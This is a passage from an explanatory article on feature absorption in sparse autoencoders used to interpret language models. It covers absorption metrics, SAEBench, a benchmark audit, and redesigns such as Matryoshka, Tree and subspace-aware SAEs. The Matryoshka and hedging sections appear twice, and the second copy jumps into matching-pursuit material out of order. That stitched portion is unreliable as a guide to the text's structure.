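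the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other 25. An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and inserting it into the model would change the answer even without any ablation. They therefore added the reconstruction error back, so that only the ablation could make a difference.

Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a drop of 6 makes the correct letter about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong one. The model's prediction of the first letter of "short" therefore depended almost entirely on a latent that appears to represent the whole word.

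To check whether the effect came from the part of latent 1085's direction along the probe, Chanin and colleagues removed that part and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect on naming the word's first letter. At a similarity of 0.12, the removed part made up only about 1.4% of the direction's squared length. The rest presumably represents the word's meaning and use.

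This is strong evidence of absorption, though for one latent in one SAE.

In a second intervention, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name the wrong letter by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and giving the latent for another letter its usual activation. On average, the best SAEs at layers 7–9 had considerable success, and SAEs with 16,000 latents worked better than those with 65,000. But results varied widely between tokens, with some edits working completely and others having no effect. Absorption would produce such failures, since setting latent 6510 to zero on "short" changes nothing when it is already zero. The averages don't show how many of the failures absorption caused.

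### How the study detects splitting

Some missed tokens result from ordinary feature splitting. In an SAE at layer 0 with an L0 of 105, two latents match the probe for L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", including the "la" inside a longer Slavic word, and latent 7657 fires on tokens such as "LC" and "LIFT". Someone who tested only latent 7112 would count every uppercase token as a miss, even though latent 7657 covers those tokens and has an accurate label.

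Chanin and colleagues find such groups with k-sparse probing. They first train a probe on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and rank the latents by weight. They then train an ordinary probe on the top latent alone, another on the top two, and so on up to 15. If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split.

For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. For N, every latent after the first added less than 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would therefore identify a split for L but not for N. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, splits were more common at lower L0.

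The threshold also separates splitting from absorption, although that isn't its stated purpose. If the main latent has near-perfect precision and 70% recall, another latent must cover about 4.5% more of the letter's tokens to raise F1 by 0.03. A latent for variants of a single word covers far fewer, so it stays out of the main group. A latent that took over a larger set of words might pass the threshold, and the study would then count it as a split even if its label had nothing to do with letters.

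### How the study counts absorption

With the main latents for a letter identified, the absorption rate takes four steps:

1. Find the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
2. Estimate how much each active latent on those tokens contributes to naming the letter, using the measure $m$.
3. Take the latent whose removal would lower $m$ the most, and check that its similarity to the probe is above 0.025.
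4. Count the token as absorbed if this latent's effect is also at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The second step uses integrated gradients, an approximation to ablation that adds up the output's sensitivity to a latent as its activation rises from a baseline to its actual value. If a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, Chanin and colleagues examine a random 200 and estimate the total from those. The rate is then

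$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

Suppose the probe is right about 1,000 tokens beginning with S, the main latents miss 200 of them, and 120 of those pass both checks. The absorption rate is 12%. The other 80 missed tokens don't count toward the rate because no single latent clearly takes over.

Passing the similarity check is only weak evidence that a latent is related to the probe. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so about one random direction in nine would have a similarity to the probe above 0.025. Chanin and colleagues describe the check mainly as a quick way to discard unrelated latents before the slower ablation step. The absorbing latents they found typically had similarities of 0.05–0.15, most of which would be very unlikely by chance.

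The required lead of 1.0 is much more demanding. The researchers say that any value from 0.5 to 3.0 would work about as well, because the effects are so large in clear cases like "short". For SAEs at layers 0–3, they also tried replacing the average wrong-letter logit in $m$ with the highest one. The curve of absorption against L0 kept nearly the same shape, and using the average gave slightly lower absorption rates.

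They regard the rate as a conservative estimate because it leaves out two situations. If the main latent still fires weakly, as it did in the synthetic experiments where the parent's strength varied, the token is not counted. If two latents both supply the letter information, neither may exceed the other by the required margin.

### Rates by width, sparsity and model

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Shi and colleagues report that the rate, averaged over letters, reached about 0.35. At that rate, the main latents do not activate on about a third of the tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and on each of those tokens a single other latent supplies most of the letter information. The rate showed no obvious trend across layers.

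Both trends fit the theory, since a wider dictionary has room for more word latents that can absorb a letter, and using one fewer active latent matters more at a lower L0. Raising L0 isn't an easy remedy, however, because the latents in less sparse SAEs also fire on more words that begin with other letters, and narrower dictionaries have more hedging.

Rates also varied widely between letters within the same SAE, and the letters most affected differed from one SAE to another. An SAE's average rate is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its "starts with S" latent is.

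To check whether absorption was specific to Gemma Scope and its JumpReLU design, Chanin and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. The Qwen SAEs had an L0 of 25–50 and explained 77–83% of the variance in the activations. The Llama SAEs had an L0 of 27–110 and explained 74–89%. The team also trained TopK SAEs on Llama, and found absorption in all three groups of SAEs.

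These comparisons show that absorption occurs in more than one model and with more than one sparsity penalty. There are too few comparisons to rank the designs, which Chanin and colleagues didn't set out to do.

### Partial and shared absorption in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of eight tests for SAEs, including a revised absorption score. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues inspected cases by hand and found many in which the main latent fired weakly or several latents compensated for the main one. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption had one or both of these patterns, so the original rate would miss most of the absorption in those SAEs.

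Their version replaces the yes-or-no decision with a share. Let $a_i$ be the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $p$ the probe direction, with both directions scaled to length 1. The latent then contributes $c_i = a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to the letter's direction. The score for a token is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} c_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} c_i + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} c_i},$$

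where "main" stands for the letter's main latents, found with the same 0.03 rule for splits, and "other" for the remaining latents with positive contributions. The score applies when the probe classifies the token correctly and the main latents supply less of the probe direction than the model's activation vector contains. Other tokens that the probe classifies correctly get a score of 0. The result for an SAE is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. (Karvonen and colleagues publish 1 minus this average, so that higher is better.)

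The two metrics can disagree completely. In the examples below, the activation vector contains one unit of the letter's direction, and the latents supply all of it:

| From the main latent | From other latents | Original metric | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 from one latent | absorbed | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 from each of two latents | not absorbed | 1.00 |
| 0.22 | 0.78 from one latent | not absorbed | 0.78 |
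| 0.90 | 0.10 from one latent | not absorbed | 0.10 |

The first row assumes that the latent's effect on the answer is large enough to pass the original test. The second assumes that the two latents have equal effects, and the third uses the proportions from the synthetic experiment on partial absorption.

The last two rows show why the SAEBench score is a less direct measure of recall. If every token looked like the last row, the average score would be 0.10 even though the main latent fired on every token. The latent's strength would be 10% too low, but this wouldn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether it fires. Chanin and colleagues had outlined similar changes, but they prefer to count only cases where the latent doesn't fire at all when measuring how well it works as a classifier.

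SAEBench also drops the ablation step, which makes the test faster and lets it run at any layer. But a high score no longer shows that the model uses the other latents' contributions.

The SAEBench definition limits which other latents may count, but the default settings effectively disable these limits. The minimum similarity to the probe is −1, the minimum share is 0, and the maximum number of latents is the dictionary size. Any active latent whose direction is even slightly similar to the probe's therefore adds to the score. These chance contributions should grow when more latents are active, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. So chance contributions can't explain the trend with sparsity, although they may raise the scores overall.

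### Results from 4,000 to 65,000 latents

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven types at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Most of their conclusions come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, which makes the widths easier to compare than in a collection of SAEs trained for different purposes.

Absorption got worse with each increase in width for every type of SAE except the nested Matryoshka SAEs, which got only slightly worse. These comparisons average over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. The same trend appeared in Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from 16,000 to a million, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

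The SAEs were trained on equal amounts of data, but a latent in a wide SAE usually fires less often, so it has fewer examples to learn from. Some of the difference between widths might therefore disappear with longer training. Karvonen and colleagues tracked two types of SAE with 16,000 latents during training and found that most of the improvement in many scores came in the first 50 million tokens, a tenth of the total. That makes undertraining a less likely explanation at that width, but they caution that larger dictionaries may need more data. The benchmark also evaluated each SAE only once, as Shi and colleagues note.

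Two other measures improved with width while absorption got worse. Wider SAEs preserved the model's predictions better, and their labels scored higher on an automated test in which a language model uses a latent's label to predict which of 14 texts activate the latent. Four of the texts activate it, and the other ten are random. A case the latent misses, such as "short", is unlikely to appear among the random texts and affect the score, so a latent can score well despite a serious gap. Someone who chose an SAE by these two measures would tend to pick a wide one with more absorption.

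Across SAE designs, too, good reconstruction didn't guarantee low absorption. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, preserved the language model's predictions better than p-annealed SAEs, which gradually change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. But p-annealed SAEs consistently had less absorption. L1 SAEs did worst on both measures.

The results differed substantially on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. If so, the test works only on models that are good enough at spelling, and a score from a weak model may reflect the model's limits as much as the SAE's.

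Another group, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), reused the SAEBench score to study compressed models in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They set half of the weights in Gemma 2 2B's attention and feed-forward matrices to zero. On the compressed model, an SAE trained on the original model had about the same absorption score as a new SAE trained on the compressed model. This suggests that a fairly drastic change to the model has little effect on the score, but the study again used first letters as the concept and the same metric.

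### The 2026 audit of SAEBench

A trend in a benchmark score is useful only if the score measures something real and varies little between runs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the tests now in SAEBench by repeating each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores as SAEs trained, and comparing the scores from three of the tests with the known truth on synthetic data.

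Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed. The first starts with a probe that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender, and checks whether ablating the latents for one attribute makes the probe better at the other. The second ablates the latents for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the probe for that class more than the other probes. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either test.

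The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. Its scores varied by about 0.2% of their average when the seed changed, compared with 23% for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents ablated. But even with this test, it was hard to tell apart SAEs that differed in only one setting.

The audit weakens one argument about absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found that most types of SAE did worse on the spurious correlation removal test as they got wider, and suggested that splitting or absorption made concepts harder to isolate. Because the test is unreliable, this result adds little support for that explanation. The absorption results don't depend on the test.

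Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it diagnoses one specific failure and is not meant to measure overall quality. That limit is reasonable, but a diagnostic score can also be noisy or miscalibrated. For example, the split between training and test tokens could affect both the probe and the choice of main latents. The change in the score is unlikely to be noise where it is consistent across widths, SAE types and two sizes of Gemma, but a small difference between two similar SAEs can't be distinguished from noise without repeated runs.

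Synthetic data could help check the score's calibration. In a synthetic model with a known hierarchy, one can count exactly how often a parent's latent does not activate while a child's latent supplies the parent's direction, then compare that count with the score.

### Limits of the test

The original rate depends on three thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand, for the gain in F1, the similarity to the probe and the lead in ablation effect. They give a range for each threshold within which the results should be similar, so the existence of absorption and its trend with width don't depend on the exact values. The rates themselves are less certain, because an average of 0.35 is the share of tokens that pass one set of rules, and SAEBench's rules would give a different number for the same SAE.

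Shi and colleagues also point out that the study does not estimate its false positive rate, which is how often the procedure would report absorption for a token on which the SAE had described the model correctly. For example, the model might store "short" as a single direction that leans slightly towards "starts with S", and later layers might read the letter directly from it. Latent 1085 would then match a real feature of the model, with nothing absorbed from elsewhere. The ablation results would look the same as under absorption, because they show that the model uses the "starts with S" part of the direction but not how that part came to be there.

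Under either explanation, the label of latent 6510 is unreliable, because the latent fails to fire on "short" and the label doesn't mention this exception. It is still uncertain whether a better SAE could close the gap. If the model has a separate "starts with S" feature that is active on "short", a better SAE should recover it. If it doesn't, no faithful dictionary would have a single latent with perfect recall.

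The probe is another source of uncertainty, since it determines both which misses count and what the letter's direction is. A logistic-regression probe is trained to separate S words from other words, and the direction it finds need not be a single feature of the model. Information can also leak between the training and test sets, because the vocabulary contains several variants of "short" and a random split can put some in each. The probe could then learn a little about the word "short" itself, which would raise the probe's similarity to latent 1085. In the original study, ablation provides a check because it measures the model's own answer, but SAEBench has no such check.

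Chanin and colleagues traced the letter information in a sample prompt and found that Gemma 2 2B moves it from the word to the end of the prompt at around layer 18. After that, ablating latents at the word has little effect on the answer, whatever those latents represent. They therefore report absorption rates only up to layer 17, although they believe that absorption continues in later layers. SAEBench found that absorption also worsened with width in a set of Gemma Scope SAEs that included layer 19. This is consistent with absorption continuing past layer 17, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the absorbed information.

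The rates also give every token in the vocabulary the same weight, though a common word like "short" appears far more often in ordinary text than most tokens do. The algebra for two features shows that absorbing a child reduces the sparsity penalty more when the child is more frequent. If this makes common words more likely to be absorbed during training, a first-letter latent would miss a larger share of the words in a typical document than of the tokens in the vocabulary. The prompts are also unlike most text because their explicit task is to name first letters, and latents may fire differently elsewhere.

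Above all, both metrics measure only first letters. Spelling favors absorption because its hierarchies have no exceptions and each letter has many children common enough to get their own latents. Most concepts people want to detect are less tidy. The calculations and synthetic experiments showed that a child that sometimes appears without its parent should absorb less of it, so rates for spelling may overestimate absorption for such concepts. They may also underestimate it for a concept whose few common subtypes make up most of its cases.

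Karvonen and colleagues expect absorption wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" and "India" implies "Asia", but their score doesn't measure those pairs. Work on redesigned SAEs has adapted the test to families of concepts. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent has a gap that a second Arabic latent fills, which could be due to absorption or ordinary splitting. To tell which, one would have to check whether the second latent's decoder column contains the general direction for Arabic script, as latent 1085's contains the direction for S.

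## Autoencoders redesigned to keep general features whole

If changing one part of an SAE's training closes the gaps in its general latents, that part probably helped cause them. Several groups have redesigned the loss, the encoder or the way latents count towards the sparsity limit, then measured absorption again. Some redesigns change more than one of these at once, so it isn't always clear which change lowered the absorption score.

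### Matryoshka SAEs

The loss of an ordinary SAE depends only on what the whole dictionary reconstructs. For the word "short", it makes no difference to the loss whether the letter information comes from the "starts with S" latent or the "short" latent. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) change this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by training several nested SAEs at once. "Matryoshka" refers to nested Russian dolls.

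The latents have a fixed order, and the researchers choose a series of sizes, for example 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. A training step then works like this:

1. The encoder computes the activations of all latents, and the usual sparsity rule decides which ones fire.
2. The decoder reconstructs the input from the first 128 latents alone, then from the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary.
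3. The loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions.

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The full loss also has a term that revives latents that never fire. The first 128 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 24,576 contribute to only one. A small prefix reconstructs best if its latents cover features that appear in many inputs, so general latents tend to come early in the order and specific ones late.

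The two-feature calculation from the theory shows why this protects a parent's latent. Put the parent's latent in an inner prefix and the child's latent outside it. When both features are present, the full dictionary still reconstructs the input perfectly at every degree of absorption $\delta$. The inner prefix, however, produces only $(1-\delta)\,w_1$, with a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. The 1 comes from the missing child and the $\delta^2$ from the missing part of the parent. With an L1 penalty on both reconstructions, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

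$$p_{11}\,(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the parent's latent would fire at 99% of its usual strength when the child is present. In an ordinary SAE the best value was $\delta = 1$, where the latent is silent.

This protection requires a prefix boundary between the two latents. If both are among the first 128, the incentive for absorption is as strong as before. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the prefix sizes at random for each batch, which lets a boundary fall between any two latents.

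They tested the idea on synthetic data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, giving each SAE as many latents as there were features. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when a child feature was present. In the Matryoshka SAE they kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true ones with only small errors. Both SAEs had the same encoder and decoder design, so this is fairly clean evidence that absorption depends on training in which general latents never have to reconstruct the input without the specific ones.

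Bussmann and colleagues also found a case of absorption unrelated to spelling, in a small model trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

In SAEs with 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka training lowered absorption considerably and made reconstruction slightly worse. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs also did well on sparse probing.

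Matryoshka SAEs can also have dead latents, which never fire. On synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the SAEs' latents became less accurate at low L0, apparently because some were dead. An extra loss term for each prefix reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

### Hedging in the small prefixes

In the calculation above, the inner prefix always misses the child, which adds 1 to the squared error. It can remove some of this error by mixing the child's direction into the parent's latent, which is called feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues raise this objection in *Feature Hedging*. Each inner prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE, and hedging is worst in narrow SAEs, so a Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging.

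The two errors change the parent's encoder in opposite directions. Absorption subtracts some of the child's direction, so the parent latent does not fire when the child is present, while hedging adds some of that direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the errors cancel by multiplying the loss of each inner prefix by a weight $\beta$. With $\beta = 0$ this is an ordinary SAE, and with $\beta = 1$ it is a standard Matryoshka SAE.

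Their toy example had a parent feature, which appeared on 25% of inputs, and three child features, each of which appeared on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The inner prefix contained only the parent's latent. At $\beta = 0$, the encoder for that latent had negative components along all three children. When only the inner loss shaped the latent, those components were positive. At $\beta = 0.25$, the two effects nearly canceled and the SAE was almost perfect. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows how far each loss pulls an SAE away from that solution, but not whether an SAE would find it from random weights.

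The cancellation became less exact when the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances. The best weight was about 0.17, which left a little of the most common child mixed into the parent's latent and a little absorption by the rarest child. A likely reason, based on the algebra, is that the best $\delta$ in the nested loss doesn't depend on how common the child is, whereas hedging grows with the child's frequency. A single weight therefore can't balance both for every child, and Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

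They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using the five sizes listed earlier and ten seeds per setting. The outermost loss had weight 1, and each smaller prefix's loss had a fixed fraction of the next larger one's weight. SAEs trained with a fraction of 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of about 0.32, did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, and their absorption score was still good.

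On spurious correlation removal, scores were instead better at higher fractions. This puzzled Chanin and colleagues, since the two tests, this one and targeted probe perturbation, should measure the same thing. Chanin's later audit found both tests unreliable, so neither result is much evidence about the best weight. The audit also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures differed between the designs by more than chance would easily explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The evidence for 0.75 therefore comes mainly from splitting and sparse probing, and any advantage over nearby values is uncertain.

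### Tree SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE has general and specific latents but does not record which specific latents belong under which general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds these relations into the dictionary. It arranges the latents in two or four layers. A latent above the first layer can have a parent in a lower layer, and its activation is set to zero whenever that parent is inactive. The loss adds up the errors of the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

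The gate prevents one form of absorption. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it cannot fire unless "starts with S" also fires. However, the parent could still fire very weakly, and a latent with a different parent could still fire in place of "starts with S".

A fixed tree also wastes latents, since a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. Every few thousand steps, Cao and colleagues move children that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parents with a larger total reconstruction error on the inputs where those parents fire. In a four-layer SAE, this brought the share of dead latents close to zero in every layer. Without it, 8% of the third layer's latents stayed dead. They still list having more dead latents than other designs as a limitation.

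Tree and Matryoshka SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80, had similar scores on the first-letter tests. Both had less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. Both designs have a nested loss and only the tree has a gate, so the nested loss probably accounts for most of the improvement. But the tree SAE reconstructed activations better than the other two. With about 6,000 latents, it also had less absorption than a Matryoshka SAE, but this advantage disappeared at 49,000.

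Earlier work called one latent the parent of another if it fired nearly every time the other did. Cao and colleagues show that this is too lenient. One latent for time expressions, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words counted as its child. The paper therefore adds a second condition. A linear probe is trained to detect when the child fires, and the decoder columns of both latents must be similar to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs contained many more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did, though some pairs in the tree still failed the second.

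Cao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a nested loss should produce such pairs. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the similarities of the parent's and child's decoder columns to the child concept's direction. If the columns are nearly at right angles, the loss on an input of strength 1 is about

$$2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2.$$

An ordinary loss would be $1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2$, which can be zero even if the parent's column is unrelated to the concept. The nested loss rules that out. But if the two columns together reconstruct the concept fully, then $S_p^2 + S_c^2 = 1$ and the nested loss becomes $1 - S_p^2$, which is lowest when the parent's column points exactly along the child's direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this outcome, an extreme form of hedging, is possible. A parent with many children can't point along all of them, which limits the problem in practice, but the calculation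 includes only one child.

If a child feature sometimes appears without its parent, the gate keeps the child's latent from activating on those inputs. The gate may reduce gaps in the general latent but create some in the specific one, and a labeler who reads only top-activating texts would miss those too.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching-pursuit SAEs instead change the encoder so that it picks latents one at a time. This seems well suited to hierarchies, because once the SAE has picked "dog" and subtracted it, the remainder contains whatever distinguishes a labrador from other dogs. Costa and colleagues (2025) introduced the design and, according to Cao and colleagues, used it to recover a toy hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct.

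In Cao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than even TopK SAEs. Their labels also scored lower.

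## Autoencoders redesigned to keep general features whole

Several groups have redesigned an SAE's loss, its encoder or the way latents count towards the sparsity limit, and then measured absorption again. If changing one of these closes the gaps in the general latents, the original version probably helped to cause them. Some redesigns change more than one at once, so when absorption falls, it isn't always clear which change was responsible.

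### Matryoshka SAEs

The loss of an ordinary SAE depends only on what the whole dictionary reconstructs, so on the word "short" it makes no difference whether the "starts with S" latent or the "short" latent supplies the letter information. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) remove this freedom by training several nested SAEs at once. The method is named after Russian nesting dolls.

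The latents have a fixed order, and the researchers choose a series of sizes, for example 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. A training step then works like this:

1. The encoder computes the activations of all latents, and the usual sparsity rule decides which ones fire.
2. The decoder reconstructs the input from the first 128 latents alone, then from the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary.
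3. The loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions.

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full loss also has a term that revives latents that never fire.) The first 128 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 24,576 contribute to only one. A small prefix reconstructs best if its latents cover features that appear in many inputs, so general latents tend to come early in the order and specific ones late.

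The two-feature calculation from the theory shows why this protects a parent's latent. Put the parent's latent in an inner prefix and the child's latent outside it. When both features are present, the full dictionary still reconstructs the input perfectly at every degree of absorption $\delta$. The inner prefix, however, produces only $(1-\delta)\,w_1$, with a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. The 1 comes from the missing child and the $\delta^2$ from the missing part of the parent. With an L1 penalty on both reconstructions, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

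$$p_{11}\,(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the parent's latent would fire at 99% of its usual strength when the child is present. In an ordinary SAE the best value was $\delta = 1$, where the latent is silent.

This protection works only if a prefix boundary falls between the two latents. If both are among the first 128, absorption improves sparsity as much as before. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the prefix sizes at random for each batch, which lets a boundary fall between any two latents.

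They tested the idea on synthetic data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, giving each SAE as many latents as features. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when a child feature was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, they kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true ones with small errors. Both SAEs had the same encoder and decoder design, so this is fairly clean evidence that absorption depends on general latents never having to reconstruct anything without the specific ones.

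Absorption subtracts some of the child's direction from the parent's encoder, so that the parent latent does not activate when the child is present, whereas hedging adds some of that direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two errors cancel by multiplying the loss of each inner prefix by a weight $\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives an ordinary SAE, and $\beta = 1$ gives a standard Matryoshka SAE.

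The toy example had a parent, present on 25% of inputs, and three children, each present on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The inner prefix contained only the parent's latent. That latent's encoder contained negative amounts of all three children at $\beta = 0$, and positive amounts when only the inner loss shaped the latent. At $\beta = 0.25$ the effects nearly canceled, and the SAE was almost perfect. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows how far each loss pulls an SAE away from that solution, but not whether an SAE would find it from random weights.

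The cancellation became less exact when the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances. The best weight was now about 0.17, which left a little of the most common child mixed into the parent's latent and a little absorption by the rarest. The algebra suggests this happens because the best $\delta$ in the nested loss doesn't depend on how common the child is, whereas hedging grows with the child's frequency. A single weight can't balance absorption and hedging for every child, and Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

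They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using the five sizes listed earlier and ten seeds per setting. The outermost loss had weight 1, and each smaller prefix had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. SAEs trained with a fraction of 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of about 0.32, did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, and still had a good absorption score.

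Scores on spurious correlation removal were instead better at higher fractions. This puzzled Chanin and colleagues, because the test should measure the same thing as targeted probe perturbation. Chanin's later audit found both tests unreliable, so neither result is strong evidence about the best weight. The audit also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures differed between the designs by more than chance would easily explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The evidence for 0.75 therefore comes mainly from splitting and sparse probing, and any advantage over nearby values is uncertain.

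One possible explanation comes from the two-feature example. On an input $w_1 + w_2$, a decoder column along $w_1$ has a dot product of 1 with the input, while a column of length 1 pointing halfway between the features has a dot product of 1.41. The SAE selects the second column, which reconstructs the input completely, so it never selects the parent's latent. Absorption therefore takes one step, whereas separate latents would take two.

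This also qualifies the promising result for tied weights. Tying the encoder and decoder weights removed absorption in a small synthetic experiment, where each latent compared its direction with the whole input, so a parent's latent responded even when the child was present. A matching-pursuit SAE has no separate encoder, so its weights are also tied in a sense, but it compares each latent's direction with what is left of the input after subtracting the contributions of earlier latents. A specific latent can remove the general feature before the general latent is selected. Absorption can therefore occur even with tied weights if the encoder has another way for one latent to keep another from activating.

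### Subspace-aware SAEs

All these designs give each latent a single decoder direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that this forces a feature to split when it needs several dimensions, as the months of the year do if they lie around a circle.

Suppose only one latent may fire for each point on a circle. To keep the error below 10% of the radius, no point can be more than about 5.7° from the nearest direction, which takes 32 latents. Halving the allowed error doubles the number. If two latents may fire at once, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction, one pointing each way along two perpendicular axes. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a feature with $d$ dimensions and radius $t$, a limit of $k < d$ active latents and an allowed error $\varepsilon$, the number of directions needed is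 at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. They also prove that an L1 penalty favors extra directions even when the existing ones already reconstruct the feature. The reason is the same shortcut that favors a "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square". This second proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

SASA replaces single latents with groups. In the main GPT-2 experiment, each group has six decoder columns, and the encoder computes six numbers for it, which can be negative. The SAE keeps the 20 groups whose numbers are largest overall and sets the rest to zero. A penalty on the sum of the singular values of each group's reconstruction map discourages the group from using more dimensions than it needs.

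Using a second direction within an active group does not count against sparsity. Leaving out the direction for "month" or "January" therefore has no benefit if the two share a group, but the usual incentive for absorption remains if they are in different groups.

### From letters to concept families

Dalili and Mahdavi scored absorption on first letters and also on ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colors, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For the families, they used natural occurrences of the words from a large text collection instead of prompts about spelling. They trained a linear probe to detect each family and used sparse probes to select the units that best represent it. The scoring thresholds are the same as for first letters. In the family test, a unit is a whole group for SASA but a single latent for the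 other designs.

The table shows the results on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each dictionary had 24,576 decoder columns and a target L0 of 120, and was trained on 300 million tokens. "Mean" absorption includes partial absorption, while "full" absorption counts only cases where all the main units are inactive.

| Type of SAE | First letters, mean | First letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full | Predictions preserved | Label score |
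|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 11.3% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 98.7% | 83.2% |

SASA had roughly half the absorption of the next best design on all four measures, but it preserved the model's predictions less well. On a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%, SASA fell short of 100% by at least three times as much as the other designs. A language model was also worse at predicting from a group's label when the group would fire, perhaps because one label has to cover several related meanings.

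The family results extend the evidence for absorption beyond spelling. In all three ordinary designs, at least a quarter of the cases that the probe detects activate none of the family's main latents but do activate another latent that supplies much of the family's direction. Ordinary splitting probably doesn't explain this, because in a family of 12 equally common members, a latent for a single member would usually raise F1 by more than 0.03 and so count as a main latent.

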